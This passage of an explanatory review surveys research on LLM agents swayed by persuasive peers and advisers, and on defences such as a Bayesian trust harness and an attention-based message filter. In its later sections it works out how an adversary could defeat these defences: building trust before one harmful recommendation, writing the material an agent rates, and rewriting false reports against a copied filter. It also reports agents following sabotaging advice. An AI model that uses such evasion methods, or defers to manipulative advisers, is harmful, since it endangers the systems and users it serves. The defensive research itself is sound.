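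Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict, with about 96% accuracy, whether the trained 8B model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the two answers using what it already knew. That works for trivia, but a model's general knowledge is almost no help in judging whether somebody altered a particular package this morning. The maintaining agent would need evidence about the source, or a way to check the claim, as well as this kind of training.

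### Knowledge questions and safety questions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 2,246 multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and safety. In its test, DuET-PD, a model answers each question and then receives three turns of argument for a different answer, which is the right one if the model was wrong and a wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers on the knowledge questions.

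In their training method, Holistic DPO, GPT-4o-mini wrote ideal replies that refuted false claims and accepted true ones. Preference optimisation then favoured these replies over the ones Llama 3.1 8B had given, and right answers over wrong ones. A resist-only version left out the examples of accepting true claims. In the table, *d′* and *c* are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Questions | Training | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | *d′* | *c* |
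|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 99% | 97% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | Resist only | 14% | 7% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge | Holistic | 89% | 74% | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Safety | None | 72% | 94% | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Safety | Resist only | 1% | 1% | Unreliable | 2.4 |
| Safety | Holistic | 70% | 14% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

On the knowledge questions, resist-only training took the model from accepting almost every challenge to accepting almost none, without changing how well it told correct challenges from wrong ones. Holistic DPO improved that ability a little, but the model still accepted about three-quarters of the wrong challenges.

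The improvement on safety questions was far larger. This may be partly because the safe answer is always the right one, so a model can do well by learning to recognise it without getting better at judging arguments. The trained model's accuracy before any challenge also rose, from 72% to 89%, which fits this explanation. An agent judging reports of tampering can't use this shortcut, because neither taking a service offline nor leaving it running is always safe. The result on knowledge questions is therefore probably a better guide to how the method would affect such an agent.

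Tan and colleagues also found that newer versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen gave up right answers on safety questions more often than older versions did, and suggest that models are becoming more sycophantic. But the newer Mistral and Qwen models also accepted many more right challenges, and their *d′* hardly changed, which means they had become more willing to accept both right and wrong challenges. Only Llama became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones.

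### Training agents to use their peers' histories

An agent that cannot judge a claim may still know which of its sources have been right before. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such histories. In their first experiments, a small model saw five earlier questions with the answers of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. It then saw their answers to a new question and gave its own.

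They trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. At first they rewarded only a correct final answer. Accuracy improved, but swapping the peers' reliability on the new question hardly affected it. For example, when the peers showed their reasoning, the swap lowered one model's accuracy on mathematics questions only from 86% to 81%. The model was mostly ignoring the history and choosing whichever current answer looked better.

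Their remedy splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been and names the most reliable one. It earns a reward for naming the right peer.
2. The model sees its summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history itself. It earns a reward for a right final answer.

When the researchers gave the same two rewards to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73% to 62%, because it learned to use the current answers to guess which peer was reliable. With the two stages separated, accuracy rose to 81%.

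Later tests used four peers, three of which gave wrong answers with persuasive arguments. The table shows accuracy on general knowledge questions when the models saw only the peers' answers. Zhou and colleagues trained the two Qwen models and ran the others with the two-stage procedure but without training.

| Model | Working alone | Two stages, peers as before | Two stages, trusted peer turns wrong |
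|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71% | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 98% | 67% |

Like a reputation score, this method fails when a trusted source starts to mislead. In the last column, all five models did worse than they would have alone. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35%. Zhou and colleagues take these drops as evidence that the models use the history.

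Having the model answer on its own first, then showing it that answer in the second stage, helped somewhat. On the science questions, when all four peers were wrong, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35% to 55%, still below the 72.5% it scored with no history.

The histories also contained only the peers' answers, not the correct ones, so a model had to infer who had been right. This is expectation-based updating, which can lock in a receiver's mistakes. On the general knowledge questions, the models named the reliable peer at least 82% of the time. On the science questions, the two Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A developer who has checked past reports could avoid this problem by giving the agent the outcomes.

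It is unclear how much of the benefit came from training. Qwen 3-4B scored 84% with the two stages and no training, slightly higher than with training, but the larger Qwen 3-8B improved from 70% to 83% with training. These tests had only 90 questions, or 40 for science, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### How six recent models responded to an adviser

These experiments mostly asked models for answers. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, revised in October 2026, tested agents that had to choose actions. Another model, GPT-5, gave them advice, which combines a recommendation with claims meant to support it. There were three kinds of task:

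- In web navigation, the agent followed links between real websites to find a safe download of a game demo. Some of the sites carried viruses or scams.
- In online commerce, it chose the best of four listings for an item, one of which was a real scam.
- In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixed a security hole safely.

The adviser knew the best choice and was instructed either to recommend it or to steer the agent away from it, in one or two persuasive sentences. The agents knew only that the message was a suggestion from another player. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed, averaged over the three kinds of task. The last two columns show the effect of a program the researchers built to protect the agents.

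| Model | No advice | Bad advice | Good advice | Bad advice, protected | Good advice, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | 73% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
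| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 66.9% | 73.9% |

On average, bad advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points and good advice raised it by 19.9. Agents that did better without advice were not significantly better at withstanding bad advice.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When asked separately to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave bad advice an average of −0.47 and good advice an average of 0.54. Every model rated good advice higher on average. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because they trust the adviser naively, not because they cannot evaluate its advice. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley's models found some flaws when examining a message on its own, but missed or disregarded them when using the message alongside others.

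Some results were weaker than the overall averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 gave bad advice an average rating of −0.17, and good links in web navigation averaged 0.05 across all models. Even if the agents had always acted on their own ratings, they would not have been completely protected.

The study used ten tasks each for commerce and code but only four for web navigation, so Claude's fall from 75% to 0% success in web navigation was only three more failed tasks. The average fall is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but there are too few tasks to rank the models reliably. The adviser was also either always helpful or always harmful, and the agents could not run the code they were judging.

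### A harness that keeps advice out of the agent's reasoning

A *harness* is a program around a model that decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. Robinson and colleagues built one around three separate queries, so that the adviser's persuasive text never reaches the part that evaluates the action. At each step the harness does the following:

1. It asks a model which action the adviser is recommending.
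2. It asks for a rating, *v*, of that action from −1 to 1, without showing the advice.
3. It asks which action the agent would choose by itself, again without showing the advice.
4. It uses *v* to update λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how useful the adviser is.
5. It compares λ with τ (tau), an estimate of the agent's own competence at the task, and chooses an action.

The update in step 4 treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing this rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − v)/2 as the probability if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability, P, that the adviser is helpful:

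P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

The harness moves λ only part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

Here |v| is the rating without its sign, so a rating near zero barely changes λ. The 0.5 is the step size the researchers chose, and λ also starts at 0.5.

In step 5, the agent's own choice gets τ points and the advised action gets λ points. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ.

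This is a demanding rule for a new adviser. From a starting λ of 0.5, P is (1 + v)/2, so one piece of good advice raises λ to:

0.5 + 0.25v²

If τ is 0.7, the agent follows a single suggestion only if *v* is above about 0.89. The average rating of good advice, 0.54, raises λ to just 0.57. An adviser whose suggestions each rate 0.5 would have to make four in a row before the agent followed one over its own judgement.

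### What the harness costs and how to set it

Compared with the unprotected agents, the harness recovered 36.4 points under bad advice and lost 17.2 under good advice. Warning agents in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points and lost 15.6. The harness is clearly better than the warning, but a developer could also have agents ignore all advice, which gives 71.2% whatever the adviser does.

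The best option depends on how much of the advice is bad. If the three kinds of task count equally and every failure is equally harmful, the unprotected agents do best when less than about 32% of the advice is bad, and ignoring all advice is best when more than about 39% is bad. The harness is best only between those figures, where it beats the better alternative by at most half a percentage point.

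The value of τ explains much of this. In commerce and code merging, the agent makes only one decision per task. If λ resets to 0.5 for each task, as the results suggest, it can end up only between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent with a τ of 0.2 will therefore follow every suggestion, and one with a τ of 0.8 will follow none. With a τ of 0.5, it will follow exactly the suggestions it rates above zero. The table averages the results for these two kinds of task.

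| Rule | Success with good advice | Success with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 95% | 31% |
| τ = 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| τ = 0.5 | 97% | 57% |
| τ = estimated competence | 78% | 65% |
| τ = 0.8 | 69% | 67% |
| No advice | 67% | 67% |

Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the agent's real competence, but in these two kinds of task a τ of 0.5 is better unless more than about 70% of advice is bad. It also beats no harness under both good and bad advice. Competence is a poor threshold here because λ is still close to its starting value after one suggestion, even an excellent one.

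Web navigation gave the opposite result. With a τ of 0.5, the agents completed 33% of those tasks with good advice, 46% with bad advice, and 79% with none. The low ratings of good links may partly explain this. It is hard to say more from four tasks, but a developer should evidently test τ on the agent's own kind of work before relying on it.

Neither λ nor τ includes the cost of an error, so the harness would apply the same rule to running an extra scan as to taking a service offline. A developer would have to adjust τ to the costs of each action.

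How well the harness works also depends on how good the ratings are. In a fourth kind of task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models rated bad moves less negatively, and the harness protected the agents less well than the warning prompt did.

### Attacking the harness

Robinson and colleagues did not test an adviser that knew about the harness. Such an adviser could exploit the harness's update rule. Suppose τ is 0.7 and the adviser makes four good suggestions, each of which the agent rates at 0.9, raising λ to 0.94. The adviser then recommends something harmful, which the agent correctly rates at −0.9. λ falls only to 0.73, which is still above τ, so the agent carries out an action it has just rated as almost the worst possible.

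The next harmful suggestion would fail, because λ would drop to about 0.45. But a single one may do enough damage if it takes a service offline or releases a password. The agent is vulnerable because its final choice uses the adviser's overall score and ignores the rating of the current action. A developer could fix this with a rule that the agent never follows a suggestion it rates below zero. The rule needs no extra queries, but the agent would also reject good suggestions that it misjudges.

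An attacker could also manipulate the rating itself. The model that rates an action doesn't see the advice, but it does see the web page, listing or code description, which the attacker may also have written, as with the forged analysis page in the earlier example. Separating the queries protects the agent from persuasive wording in the advice, but it adds no independent evidence.

### Filtering messages by their attention patterns

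Another design checks each message before the agent uses it. A message filter by He and colleagues uses *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word affects what a language model is processing. They found that untrustworthy messages produced different patterns from ordinary ones across the many attention components, called heads, in Llama 3.1 8B.

The filter passes each message through this model and records the average attention from each of its 32 head positions. Six simple statistical classifiers then estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate is above its threshold, the filter blocks the message. The researchers trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, and each bad message had only one of these faults.

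In teams of agents under four kinds of attack, the filter caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. Asking a model to rate the messages, or measuring how improbable their wording was, caught 43% to 68%. The filter wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions the teams had answered correctly. In one fully connected team, an attack meant to make the agents refuse their task succeeded 95% of the time without the filter and 24% with it. The filter took about 0.4 seconds per message, while asking a model took nearly 12 seconds.

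The filter is worse at judging truth than these results suggest. On the researchers' own collection, it recognised 99% of irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. It caught 91% of false statements but flagged 33% of messages that were not false. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. Searching would help check public facts but probably not a report of an attack that began 20 minutes ago. The other five scores are little help in judging whether a report of tampering is true.

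The filter also removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the experiments this removed every attacker and no honest agent, but these attackers did not try to stay below the limit. Suppose the filter flags 85% of an attacker's false messages and 8% of its honest ones. If three-quarters of its messages are false, about 66% of them all will be flagged, and the attacker will not be removed.

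He and colleagues discuss attackers that know about the filter but did not test any. They argue that such an attacker could not realistically see the trust scores, and so could not adjust its messages to get past the filter. But Llama 3.1 8B is freely available and the researchers have released their code and data, so an attacker could build a copy of the filter and rewrite a false report until the copy accepted it.
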